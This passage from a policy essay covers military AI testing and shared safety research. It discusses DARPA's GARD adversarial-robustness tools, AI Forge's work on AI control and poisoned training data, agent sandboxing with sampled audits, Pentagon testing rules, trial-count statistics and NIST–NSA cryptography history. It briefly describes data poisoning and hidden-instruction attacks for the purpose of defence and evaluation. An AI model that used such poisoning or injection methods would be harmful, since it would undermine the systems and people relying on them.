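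Secrecy can also lead several organisations to do the same work. If the method in the earlier example were worth 12 to each user instead of 4, each of the five would find it worth developing alone. Together they would spend 50 on something they could have had for 10, and occupy five teams of scarce experts. Some repetition is worth paying for, however. CNAS wants agencies to consider buying from at least two independent developers and to support a variety of outside evaluators, because one evaluator will catch a flaw that another misses. It makes sense to build a tool once and let several groups check the results.

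### Sharing with rivals

In 2018 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, published advice to armed forces about AI. Google had just announced that it would stop supplying AI to the US military's drone programme when its Project Maven contract ended. Thousands of Google employees had urged the company to give up the work, and some had begun to resign.

EFF recommended that armed forces support civilian leadership of AI research and focus their own use of AI on areas such as logistics, maintenance and defensive cybersecurity, away from selecting and attacking targets. It also wanted them to fund open, international research on making AI systems predictable and robust. EFF expected officials to be tempted to classify this research once they realised how much their own systems depended on it, and urged them not to.

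The main reason for sharing was that one country's accident can endanger others. EFF pointed out that in peacetime, neither the United States nor Russia would want the other to deploy autonomous weapons that react unexpectedly to situations missing from their training data. In the arithmetic above, L would then be negative, because a rival's use of the method would make everyone safer.

The case for sharing is strongest for research that prevents accidents. Sharing research on resisting deception can put an army at a disadvantage. If it uses a painted pattern to hide its missile launchers from enemy software, a published defence against such patterns could help the enemy find them. EFF left open whether Western countries should try to lead in reliable AI or share everything with rival powers. It thought they might manage both, since corporate and academic research teams often compete while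 publishing their work.

Some of the advice now looks dated. EFF was mainly concerned with image classifiers and systems that learn by trial and error, such as game-playing programs. It wanted AI kept out of most command and intelligence work for the near future. The Pentagon has since bought language models for planning campaigns, and Google was one of four companies that signed agreements with it in July 2025. The argument about accidents holds up better because it does not depend on the kind of AI involved.

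### DARPA's public tools

DARPA has paid for open safety research. Its *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* describes a programme, GARD, that looked for defences against broad categories of attack. The researchers came from IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago, MITRE and Two Six Technologies. In December 2021, DARPA announced that it was releasing their tools to the public (DARPA, 2021).

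One of these, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, lets a developer attack a model to measure how well it resists. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* lists four kinds of threat it covers: altering a model's inputs, corrupting its training data, copying the model by sending it many queries, and extracting private information about its training data. A second tool, Armory, runs the attacks in set scenarios so that different teams can repeat one another's tests. The release also included training materials and photographs of adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that confuse software when placed in a real scene.

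Shared tests of this kind are useful because researchers can easily overrate a defence. Suppose a program finds 90 of 100 vehicles in ordinary pictures, but only 30 after an attacker has altered them. A new defence raises the figure to 75, but the attacker in this test did not know about the defence. When another team designs an attack to get round it, the program finds only 35. The first team reported its result honestly but had tested against the wrong kind of attack, and the error would have been harder to catch if nobody else could have run the defence. According to Executive Gov (2021), GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, wanted the tools to help researchers avoid common mistakes that weaken their defences.

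Draper said in the announcement of the tools that the programme was "taking a page from cryptography", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Cryptographers usually publish their ciphers and keep only the keys secret, because a cipher that fails as soon as an enemy learns how it works is not safe to use. The comparison is imperfect, because some ciphers have withstood years of public attack, but researchers have no equally trusted defence for image classifiers or language models.

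DARPA's toolbox included attack software that anyone could download, including people who wanted to fool a self-driving car. Sharing it probably gave attackers only modest additional help. IBM had started the toolbox as an open-source project before GARD improved it, so attackers did not have to wait for DARPA. EFF had also noted in 2018 that attackers could fool a classifier fairly efficiently without seeing how it worked inside. Developers who had never tested their models against an attack could learn much from the toolbox.

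The case for openness is weaker for a flaw in a particular fielded system. If testers discover which pattern hides a lorry from a certain drone's software, that knowledge is very useful to the drone's operators and to their enemy, but of little use to a hospital. The testers have good reason to keep the pattern secret at least until they have repaired the drone. They could still publish the technique they used to find the pattern, as long as the technique doesn't reveal it.

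Both civilians and the military use GARD's tools. IBM donated the toolbox to the Linux Foundation, an open-source software non-profit. *Armory-library* adapted the GARD testbed for general users of machine learning. The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is the set of testing tools run by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. JATIC's *Introduction to HEART* describes a selection from the toolbox that is now part of JATIC. The toolbox thus passed from a company laboratory through a defence research programme into public use, and military testers then adopted part of it.

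Draper had hoped for roughly this. *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, lists the armed forces, other parts of government and private companies among the intended users, and describes a related programme for specifically military needs. The reuse is good evidence that developers found the tools worth having, but weaker evidence that their systems became harder to attack, which adoption numbers can't show. Sharing tools also carries risks. EFF warned that when machines share code, someone who can seize one drone may be able to seize them all, and testers who all rely on the same library may all miss the same attack.

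### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF) on three subjects. Interpretability is the study of why a model behaves as it does. AI control is the study of how to keep a system within limits and correct it when it departs from what its operators want. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep working under deliberate attack. The result is AI Forge, which Marge manages. In January 2026 its organisers brought together eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA published 15 research challenges in June.

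DARPA has announced the size of individual projects but not a total budget. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes several awards a year for projects that last up to a year and cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, gives a cap of $1.5 million for each project in the first round. Ten projects at that cap would cost $15 million, not counting the computing power and access to frontier models that the programme provides separately. That could support some useful university research, but it is very little compared with the $3 trillion that Marge's slides describe as already spent and available for the programme to build on.

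By late August 2026 the first round had closed to applicants, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. The platform then listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. Projects last 12 months, so the first are unlikely to finish before the second half of 2027. For now, GARD provides much better evidence of what joint research can produce than AI Forge does.

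Many of the challenges that DARPA presents as unique to national security look like shared safety problems. One is poisoned training data. A small number of manipulated files can plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and no one can realistically check everything in a collection drawn from the internet. DARPA therefore wants methods that limit how much any suspect part of the data can influence the model, which a bank would also want. Another challenge is to build secure enclosures for AI agents, so that an agent working with secrets of different classifications cannot leak one set into another. The same design could keep a law firm's client information separate. Checking every action before it happens would be too slow, so DARPA suggests requiring prior approval only for the riskiest actions and auditing a sample of the rest.

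The challenge on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use, is more clearly military. An enemy can feed such a system misleading data a little at a time. DARPA holds that the operational benefits outweigh this risk, because periodic retraining is often too slow for a changing battlefield. A hospital could reasonably decide the opposite and wait for a tested update. Researchers can study how to tell a harmless change in the data from an attack without settling whether DARPA or the hospital is right.

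AI Forge shares its results fairly openly but is more restrictive about who can take part. Projects should release their work under permissive open-source licences, which let almost anyone use and modify it. People who already have a copy can normally keep using it, so a later policy change, like the halt to CAISI's publications, would harm future research more than past releases. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part if they get approval before the pitching stage. FFRDCs and national laboratories are not eligible. The rules on foreign researchers fall well short of the international collaboration that EFF recommended, although researchers abroad should be able to use whatever the projects release.

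Some civilian researchers may refuse to work with the military, as the Google protest showed. The number of universities that joined AI Forge suggests that refusal is far from universal, and some people in the alignment community have welcomed the programme. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, called its work a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems. However, DARPA accepted only one response from each university, authorised by a senior administrator, so the number of universities is weak evidence of how many individual researchers are willing. Military money may also change what universities choose to study. Sharing research openly makes refusals less of a problem, because a researcher who will not take DARPA's money can still publish a defence that DARPA's engineers then use. This will be less reassuring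 to researchers who object to any military use of their work.

With so many partners, it can also be hard to tell who is responsible for a decision, and any of them could plausibly blame another for funding a poor project. Universities send proposals to Riverside Research, a non-profit, which passes them to a governing council that chooses the projects. Riverside Research negotiates the contracts. DARPA leads the programme and NSF co-leads it. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, and only NSF and CAISI are outside defence and intelligence.

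That weakness is tolerable in a research programme, where a bad choice usually wastes a grant. It would be serious in a body that decided whether a weapon was safe to field. AI Forge does not make such decisions, but one of its challenges is to develop robustness tests credible enough to support them. An official who relies on such a test to approve a system should still have to answer for that decision, and not be able to pass the responsibility back to the council.

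The companies' role needs more scrutiny. They helped choose the challenges, and DARPA told universities that company representatives might review their responses. Companies know their own models best, so their advice is valuable, but they have a reason to steer attention away from weaknesses that would embarrass them. Open publication lets outsiders check the research that AI Forge pays for, but it doesn't show them the proposals that the council turned down.

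## What can military testing establish that civilian research cannot?

A university could use the public tools from DARPA's GARD programme to measure how easily a painted pattern hides a missile launcher from software. It would not know which patterns a particular enemy uses, or what a tired crew does when the software identifies a vehicle as a lorry but an intelligence report lists it as a launcher. Armed forces are more likely to find out because they hold secret intelligence about enemy equipment, own ranges where they can jam signals and fire weapons, and can order trained crews to take part.

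The main US policy on weapons that choose their own targets is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both must go through realistic tests against opponents who adapt. The directive calls on officials to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the aims of the mission, so a weapon cannot pass by never firing.

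An update to the directive was due in September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Department has issued one. In July, Tan was still calling for an update because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant (*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026).

### From the requirement to the battlefield

A drone crew might use software to find missile launchers, while the crew decides what to attack. Testing starts with the requirement, before the software is built. The requirement has to be measurable, such as "finds at least 90 per cent of launchers in daylight, with no more than one false alarm an hour" rather than "finds launchers reliably". A measurable requirement may still set the wrong goal. If the software takes four minutes to confirm a launcher and the enemy moves its launchers every three, finding 90 per cent of them is of little use,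 because each will have moved before it is confirmed.

In *Safe and Effective*, CNAS recommends that programme offices keep revising such measures with testers and operators, because a good technical score may not mean good performance on the mission. It also wants contracts to require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not overlook a component that needs special attention. A civilian laboratory can check whether a requirement is measurable, but only the armed forces are likely to know how long an enemy's launchers stay in one place or how many false alarms a crew can investigate during a flight.

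Simulation comes next, and continues alongside the later steps. The Department of Defense's manual for operational testing calls for a mixture of real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. Testers can run thousands of simulated flights, change one condition at a time and safely try things that would destroy a real drone. The military's special contribution is intelligence on how an enemy's jammers, radars and decoys behave. CNAS recommends giving contractors and testers a common set of validated simulation tools, possibly including models of the enemy, so that each programme does not have to build its own. That would save money, but a mistake in a shared model of the enemy would affect every programme that used it.

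A simulated launcher also looks the way its programmers expect one to look. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) accepts that digital models need live data to keep matching real operations.

For developmental tests, Directive 3000.09 requires repeated cyber tests, an analysis of unexpected behaviour, and a check that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms using new data. Quick reprogramming is useful if the enemy is likely to repaint its launchers after the first attack. The Department of Defense's guidebook for these tests recommends adding formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software has a certain property. Engineers might prove that the drone's flight software will never take it outside a set area, whatever the image classifier reports. They could not use formal methods to prove that the classifier recognises launchers, because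 nobody can write a complete mathematical description of what a launcher looks like.

Universities and companies could do much of the developmental work if they had the software. They know as much as any army about testing a program with random inputs or unusual combinations of settings. The military still has to supply the enemy's techniques and the classified networks the software will run on.

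### Testing the crew as well

Live trials include the operators, who can correct the machine's errors or overrule its right answers. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) points out that an AI with 95 per cent reliability may do worse in practice than one with 90 per cent if its errors are harder for people to correct.

In a hypothetical example with 1,000 decisions per system, system A makes 50 errors and its operators correct 10, leaving 40. System B makes 100 errors, but its display makes them easier to spot, so its operators correct 80, leaving 20. System B is better, although its algorithm is wrong twice as often. But if B's operators also lose patience and overrule 30 of its 900 right answers, the total rises to 50 errors, and A is better. Testing the two algorithms alone would miss both effects.

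DARPA met the second of these problems in its Air Combat Evolution programme, which developed AI for air combat. Expert test pilots could override the AI, and often did too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, draws on CNAS's account of the case to argue for testing teams of people and AI early and at length. CNAS also cautions designers that novel tactics may improve a system's measured performance but put off the people who have to rely on it.

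Researchers can study mistrust of machines with students or airline pilots, and the findings may well apply to fighter pilots. But Helmer and colleagues say no validated way exists to simulate the people in a human-machine team. Testers therefore need real drone crews, who are few and busy, to learn how crews will treat a particular tool.

An operational test of the launcher software could give it to an ordinary unit and let an opposing force hide its vehicles as it likes. Under the manual, testers should base their withheld data on existing scenarios, such as those the Department uses for defence planning, and include erroneous inputs. A "trusted agent" helps maintain the withheld data. Separate survivability tests must include attempts to poison the system's data, evade the system and extract information from it.

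Testing against an opposing force is the step civilians are least able to reproduce, because it needs secret scenarios, large areas of land or sea and often live weapons. The US government also plans a test range for national-security AI. But an opposing force can only imitate what its own side knows or guesses about the enemy, so even the most realistic exercise will leave out tactics that nobody has thought of.

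Testing continues once the system is in use. The manual requires a monitoring plan, timely detection of changes in incoming data, and support for automatic alerts or a return to an earlier version if performance worsens. The directive requires further tests of changes made after initial operational testing, to confirm that they have not damaged critical safety features. Boardman, a scientist at Britain's defence laboratory, warns that testers may have to repeat their work quickly and in the theatre of war when conditions change.

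At this stage, only the armed forces have records of what the software flagged, what the crew did and, sometimes, what was actually there. If they keep those records carefully, they can learn about failures that no one thought to test for. A fault in the underlying commercial model could also affect its civilian customers, who will not hear about it unless the military discloses it.

### How many trials are enough?

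Realistic trials are expensive, and it takes a great many of them to show that a failure is rare. Let p be the chance of failure on each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough failure-free trials to make that chance 5 per cent or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

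Testers need 299 trials for a failure rate of 1 per cent and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1 per cent. The number is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate.

Engineers in safety-critical industries use "safety integrity levels" to specify how often a system may fail when called on. Khlaaf and West (2025) give the standard bands in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Applying the formula to the upper limit of each band shows how quickly testing becomes impractical.

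| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure must be below | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 29 |
| 2 | 1 per cent | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.01 per cent | 29,956 |

A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, half the limit for level 2, it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. Testers can allow one failure and still support the same claim if they run 473 trials.

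The trials must also be independent. Ten flights past the same launcher on the same morning are not ten independent trials, because whatever causes an error on one flight will probably cause it on the others. The result applies only to the software version and conditions tested. If all 299 trials took place in the desert, they provide little evidence about how the software performs in snow.

If each trial takes a crew one hour, 299 trials take more than seven working weeks at eight hours a day. If the leading model changes every month, as Emil Michael said, a tool that always used the leading model would get a new one before the crew had finished testing the old one. The directive's requirement for extra tests after a change is sensible, but requiring tests does not supply the time or crews to run them.

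Helmer and colleagues expect most systems to get tens of human test participants at best. If 30 crews each complete one trial without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 9.5 per cent. That may be good enough for software that sorts maintenance requests. For software that helps choose what to attack, testers would need other evidence, such as thousands of tests of the model alone, simulations checked against live trials, and mathematical proofs about the parts that limit the damage. Live trials are then most valuable for finding failures that other methods would miss, and testers can design them for that purpose instead of trying to prove that failure is rare.

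### Which systems have to be tested?

Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. For the second approval, the officials must confirm that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or intended surroundings requires a new review.

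The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review, though not from testing. They include semi-autonomous weapons and some operator-supervised systems that defend ships or bases. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not cover software that is not part of a weapon system, so Thunderforge, the Pentagon's planning tool, appears to be exempt, though its advice could influence many more attacks than a single autonomous weapon would make.

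Congress has partly closed this gap. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, gave the Pentagon until 1 June 2026 to set up a team to assess AI models. The team has until June 2027 to produce a standard framework covering test procedures, documentation, security and ethical principles. The Department must then assess all its major AI systems by the start of 2028. Unlike the directive, the law covers ordinary business software as well as military operations.

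To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users in the Department each year and be linked to an important information system. A targeting tool with 300 specialist users would not qualify, whatever harm it could do. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer leads the team, whose members include technology and acquisition officials from across the Department. The law does not list the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office gives independent opinions on weapons, as a member. That office may therefore have no say in the framework, although the Secretary of Defense can add other offices to the team.

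The same law also requires the framework to include procedures for using assessments by other government agencies. Military testers could then use civilian evidence instead of repeating work on the underlying model.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, a separate provision for intelligence agencies, requires testing standards proportionate to risk for common uses such as machine translation and object recognition. It also requires standards for secure computers on which agencies can test a model before buying it. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, section 1061 of the act gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Department's legal analysis. These provisions require more testing and reporting, but let the defence and intelligence agencies decide how much testing is enough.

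### The case for letting the military lead

In defence-led testing, real users find faults that nobody anticipated in the specification, and fixing them is cheapest early in development. CNAS therefore wants operators to work alongside developers from the start. An exercise can also reveal a use for a tool that neither the army nor the supplier had planned.

Testing by suppliers is unlikely to replace military testing. The Federation of American Scientists memo argues that the Department has depended too much on pilot schemes led by suppliers, and that outside companies cannot fully reproduce its knowledge of missions and classified threats. It recommends benchmarks for particular regions and tasks, including measures of accuracy under stress and compliance with rules of engagement. It proposes adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research, and acknowledges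 that evaluating a single advanced model can cost millions. Under its proposal, the military would lead but still rely on civilian agencies such as NIST for technical expertise.

The best argument for adopting military AI quickly is that delay also harms people. If a tool would help crews avoid attacking civilians by mistake, an army that waits for 2,995 perfect trials before using it will keep making mistakes that the tool could have prevented. Meanwhile, an enemy may be learning from its own experiments. The Pentagon takes this view in its January 2026 AI strategy, which treats AI adoption as a race in which "speed wins". Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, reports that the strategy also orders a review of funding for exercises and experiments that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomy.

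That order could weaken the experiments it is meant to encourage. An experiment is informative only if the unit running it is free to report that the tool made things worse and to leave it out next time. A commander who expects to lose money by dropping AI has a reason to keep using it, and perhaps to make the results sound better than they were.

Ukraine is the most extreme example of learning quickly from real users. Brave1, a government-backed technology accelerator, invites foreign companies to try their products at the front through its "Test in Ukraine" programme. Companies get feedback from combat almost at once, without waiting months for test permits. Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy, points out that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences when a product fails. A country under attack may reasonably accept that risk, but it is much harder to justify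 for an army at peace, which has time to test on a range first.

### Secrecy and weak feedback

Many of the mistakes civilian AI makes are visible to people who can complain. A judge may notice a legal citation that a chatbot invented, and applicants can sue if hiring software discriminates. Sullivan argues that this feedback is much weaker in the armed forces. Classification keeps data from independent researchers, and the state secrets privilege can keep it out of court. Some of the strategy's initiatives are described only in classified annexes.

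The armed forces can also struggle to recognise their own mistakes. Sullivan cites military research that attributed about half of all civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification and found confirmation bias (the tendency to see what one expects) to be a recurring problem. Someone who has approved an attack has reasons to believe the target was genuine, so their report is a doubtful source of ground truth for testing software.

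An independent office inside the government can make up for some of this, because its staff can read secret results and do not have to defend the programme. DOT&E has done this job in the United States, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 45, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). A defence official told DefenseScoop that the 94 were 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. The order allowed for 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, so the whole reduction fell on civilians.

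Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). That is about $6 million for each post cut, so most of the saving would have to come from something other than salaries. The order also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, a watchdog group that opposes the cuts.

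Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. This is plausible for familiar kinds of equipment, because the services still run the tests. But GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the testing of 173 weapon systems, nearly four for each of the 45 posts. The office also now has far fewer people for the added work of extending its 2024 manual to generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

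Secrecy can keep outsiders from learning a great deal, as the case of a school in Minab, Iran, shows. The school was hit in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that about 120 children died. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

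AI's role in the strike is in dispute. US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir that helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, and said a human makes the final decision.

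Each possible cause calls for a different remedy. If the intelligence was old, the data feed needs fixing, while ignored warnings suggest a problem of command. If officers relied too heavily on the software, testers should re-examine how crews and software work together. A fault in the model could affect other customers too. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, or at least the type of failure, civilian researchers cannot tell whether any of their work would have helped.

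The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a draft for the next defence authorisation act, lists a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Department. Such a programme could help, depending on who can read the reports.

### Are general evaluations lowering the standard?

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think the problem begins well before AI is used in combat. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations are replacing the strict methods of safety engineering with looser ones described in the same words. They call this "safety revisionism".

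In traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from a particular use of a technology. Engineers then have to show that the system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and West use nuclear power as their model. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers could estimate the risk, but Starr thought that in a democracy they should not decide how much of it the public had to accept.

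The evidence that a system meets its limit may be a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies apply the term to much broader claims, such as that a model will not try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. These claims usually have no numerical limit and are not tied to a particular use. The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In computer security it means a realistic attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to it, but AI companies often use the term for trying to make a model produce harmful text.

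Khlaaf and West contrast general benchmarks with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle for land, sea and air. They say the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which assessed generative AI for military use, made the same mistake by evaluating broad capabilities instead of starting from established safety methods. They add that a unit set up for rapid experiments then replaced it. They fear that officials will read familiar terms such as "safety case" and assume that a model has met the old standard. They also expect lower military standards to spread to civilian infrastructure, since each sector borrows from the other. The AI Now Institute sees strong grounds for a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous evidence can support them.

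One could reply that the older methods do not work on general-purpose models. The Pentagon's own guidebook says that many AI components cannot be tested comprehensively and that results from particular tests are hard to generalise. On this view, an imperfect evaluation is better than none, and general evaluations could hardly have replaced a mature procedure for language models if the Pentagon's main test guidance did not have one.

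The reply is right about the methods but does not answer the main objection. If no one can show that a system is safe enough for a task, that is normally a reason not to use it for that task. Pilots would not accept an uncertified aircraft just because its manufacturer had found it too complicated to certify. The difficulty of testing a model also does not determine who should decide how many deaths are tolerable.

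Khlaaf and West go too far elsewhere. They describe neural networks as unable to solve tasks outside their training data, which is too sweeping for current models, although unfamiliar conditions still cause errors that are hard to predict. They also reject human performance as a measure of acceptable risk because machines fail in different ways from people. A limit that only required software to match the average analyst would be too weak. But an official choosing between software and a tired analyst has to compare them, especially if misidentification already causes about half of all incidents of civilian harm.

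General evaluations are more useful for ruling models out than for approving them. If a model follows hidden instructions in one document out of five, there is good reason to keep it away from captured documents, whatever the mission. But a commander whose model resisted them all in a laboratory still does not know how it will behave on a classified network, with a particular crew, against an enemy who has studied it.

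The usefulness of the older methods also depends on the task. Translating shipping forms is a narrow job, and a translator can tell whether a language model has made a serious mistake. Officials could set a maximum rate of 1 per cent for serious mistakes, and testers could run several hundred independent trials in a few days. For a model that advises on a whole campaign, nobody can define failure for every case, let alone run 2,995 realistic campaigns. Officials can still restrict what such a model does and test those restrictions, but they have no comparable evidence that its advice is sound.

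Section 1533 would allow the Pentagon to make this distinction, since it requires the level of assessment to depend on the risk of each use. It calls for the framework to include performance standards, but does not require a numerical limit on failures or specify who should set one.

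## What happened when computer security was divided between NIST and NSA?

The United States has divided responsibility for computer security between a civilian and a defence agency since the 1970s. NIST sets standards for encrypting the government's unclassified information, and banks and software companies around the world use many of them. The NSA advises NIST because of its expertise in codes, but its job also includes breaking them. Its defensive staff want strong encryption, while its intelligence staff benefit if foreign targets use weak encryption. Those targets often buy the same products as the users the NSA is trying to protect.

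An encryption algorithm scrambles a message using a secret key, which is a string of bits (ones and zeros). A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, asked for an algorithm to protect unclassified government data. It received few responses and asked again in 1974. IBM then submitted an algorithm, and NIST asked the NSA to help evaluate it. The algorithm became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

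Critics thought the 56-bit key was too short. They also suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the S-boxes, the tables that do much of the scrambling, because IBM would not explain how it had chosen them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reported that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. IBM had kept some of its reasons secret at the NSA's request.

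Coppersmith gave the reasons 16 years later, in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that he and his colleagues at IBM had known since 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, an attack that academics only worked out in the late 1980s. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a known way and looks for patterns in how the results differ. The IBM team chose S-boxes that resist this. After talking to the NSA, they kept quiet about the attack because it was powerful against many other ciphers. Against DES, the best published version needed about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages, all chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the victim's key, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

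The critics were right that the key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours, according to *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021), a history by the official who led that project at NIST. At the same speed, a 64-bit key would have taken 256 times as long, or about 20 months.

Experts still disagree about why the DES key was so short. Edward Felten of Princeton University and Steven Lipner of Microsoft discussed it in their reports for *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), an outside review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. Felten knew of no technical justification for choosing 56 bits over 64, and thought the choice might be an early sign of the NSA's mixed motives. Lipner pointed out that a key shorter than the 128 bits of IBM's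 earlier cipher made DES easier to build with the chips of the time.

The trouble also had causes other than the NSA. Most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted in 1978 thought DES would be adequate for at least five to ten years. NIST did not withdraw DES until 2005, partly because organisations that had already installed it wanted to keep it.

DES shows that a secretive agency can help improve a public standard. But for more than 15 years, outsiders could not tell whether the unexplained S-boxes made the algorithm stronger or weaker. They could at least study the algorithm, because the government had published all of it.

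### Who was in charge?

In 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which widened the NSA's role in protecting government computers. GAO's *Computer Security Research and Training Act of 1985* (1985) described the directive as covering both military and civilian information security without clearly dividing the responsibilities. A senior NSA official, Clinton Brooks, later wrote in a memo that the NSA had "engineered" the directive, which gave the agency's director responsibility for all US information systems and removed NIST from the job. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained the memo through a freedom-of-information request and quotes it in *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

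U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) gave NIST back the job of setting standards for federal systems that held sensitive but unclassified information, while military and intelligence systems stayed outside its authority. The act divided the work by the information a computer held, not by the technology. NIST had to use the NSA's technical guidelines only as far as it judged them suitable. The president could overrule a standard, but could not delegate that power and had to notify two congressional committees and publish a notice.

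In March 1989 the NSA's director and NIST's acting director signed an agreement on how to carry out the law, as The Christian Science Monitor's *COMMERCE DEPARTMENT TO PROTECT SENSITIVE INFORMATION* (1989) reported. The agreement set up a working group, with three members from each agency, to review new security techniques before NIST made them public. If the agencies could not resolve a dispute within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and it could then go to the president through the National Security Council. NIST could not act in the meantime.

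Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, testified to Congress for GAO that the memorandum appeared to give the NSA more than the advisory role the law intended. The president could now stop a standard before the secretary of commerce issued it, so Congress might never hear about it. NIST answered that the memorandum's review process covered only proposals for new research, and that the NSA had shown compelling security reasons for wanting it. Socolar replied that the NSA could still seriously delay a project that NIST thought worthwhile. He also objected that NIST had agreed to accept the NSA's ratings of secure computer systems without its own evaluation.

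Socolar accepted that the wording might matter less than how the two agencies behaved, and his testimony came too early to show whether the NSA ever used the procedure to block a standard. The agencies revised the agreement in 2010. The new version of the paragraph still provided for review before disclosure but dropped the 60-day limit and the route to the president. Felten thought the revised agreement fitted the law better.

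### A secret cipher and an open competition

In 1993 the government announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting communications that let officials with a court order recover the key. Its cipher, Skipjack, was classified. To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts examine it, and they found no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut.

The experts who reviewed Skipjack seem to have been right about its strength. When the government published the cipher in 1998, cryptographers considered it strong for its 80-bit key. But Smid writes that the experts' report changed few minds at the time. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a security failure in the key-recovery system built around the cipher. Smid asks whether a larger group of designers would have avoided it. Few customers wanted the technology anyway, since foreign buyers had little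 reason to trust a product that gave American officials access.

NIST held an open competition to replace DES. In January 1997 it announced plans for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) with a published algorithm, and at a public workshop that April participants agreed on key sizes of at least 128 bits. NIST then invited anyone to submit a design. It could not pay entrants, but it could offer them the honour of winning, and the competition gave other researchers a good subject for papers.

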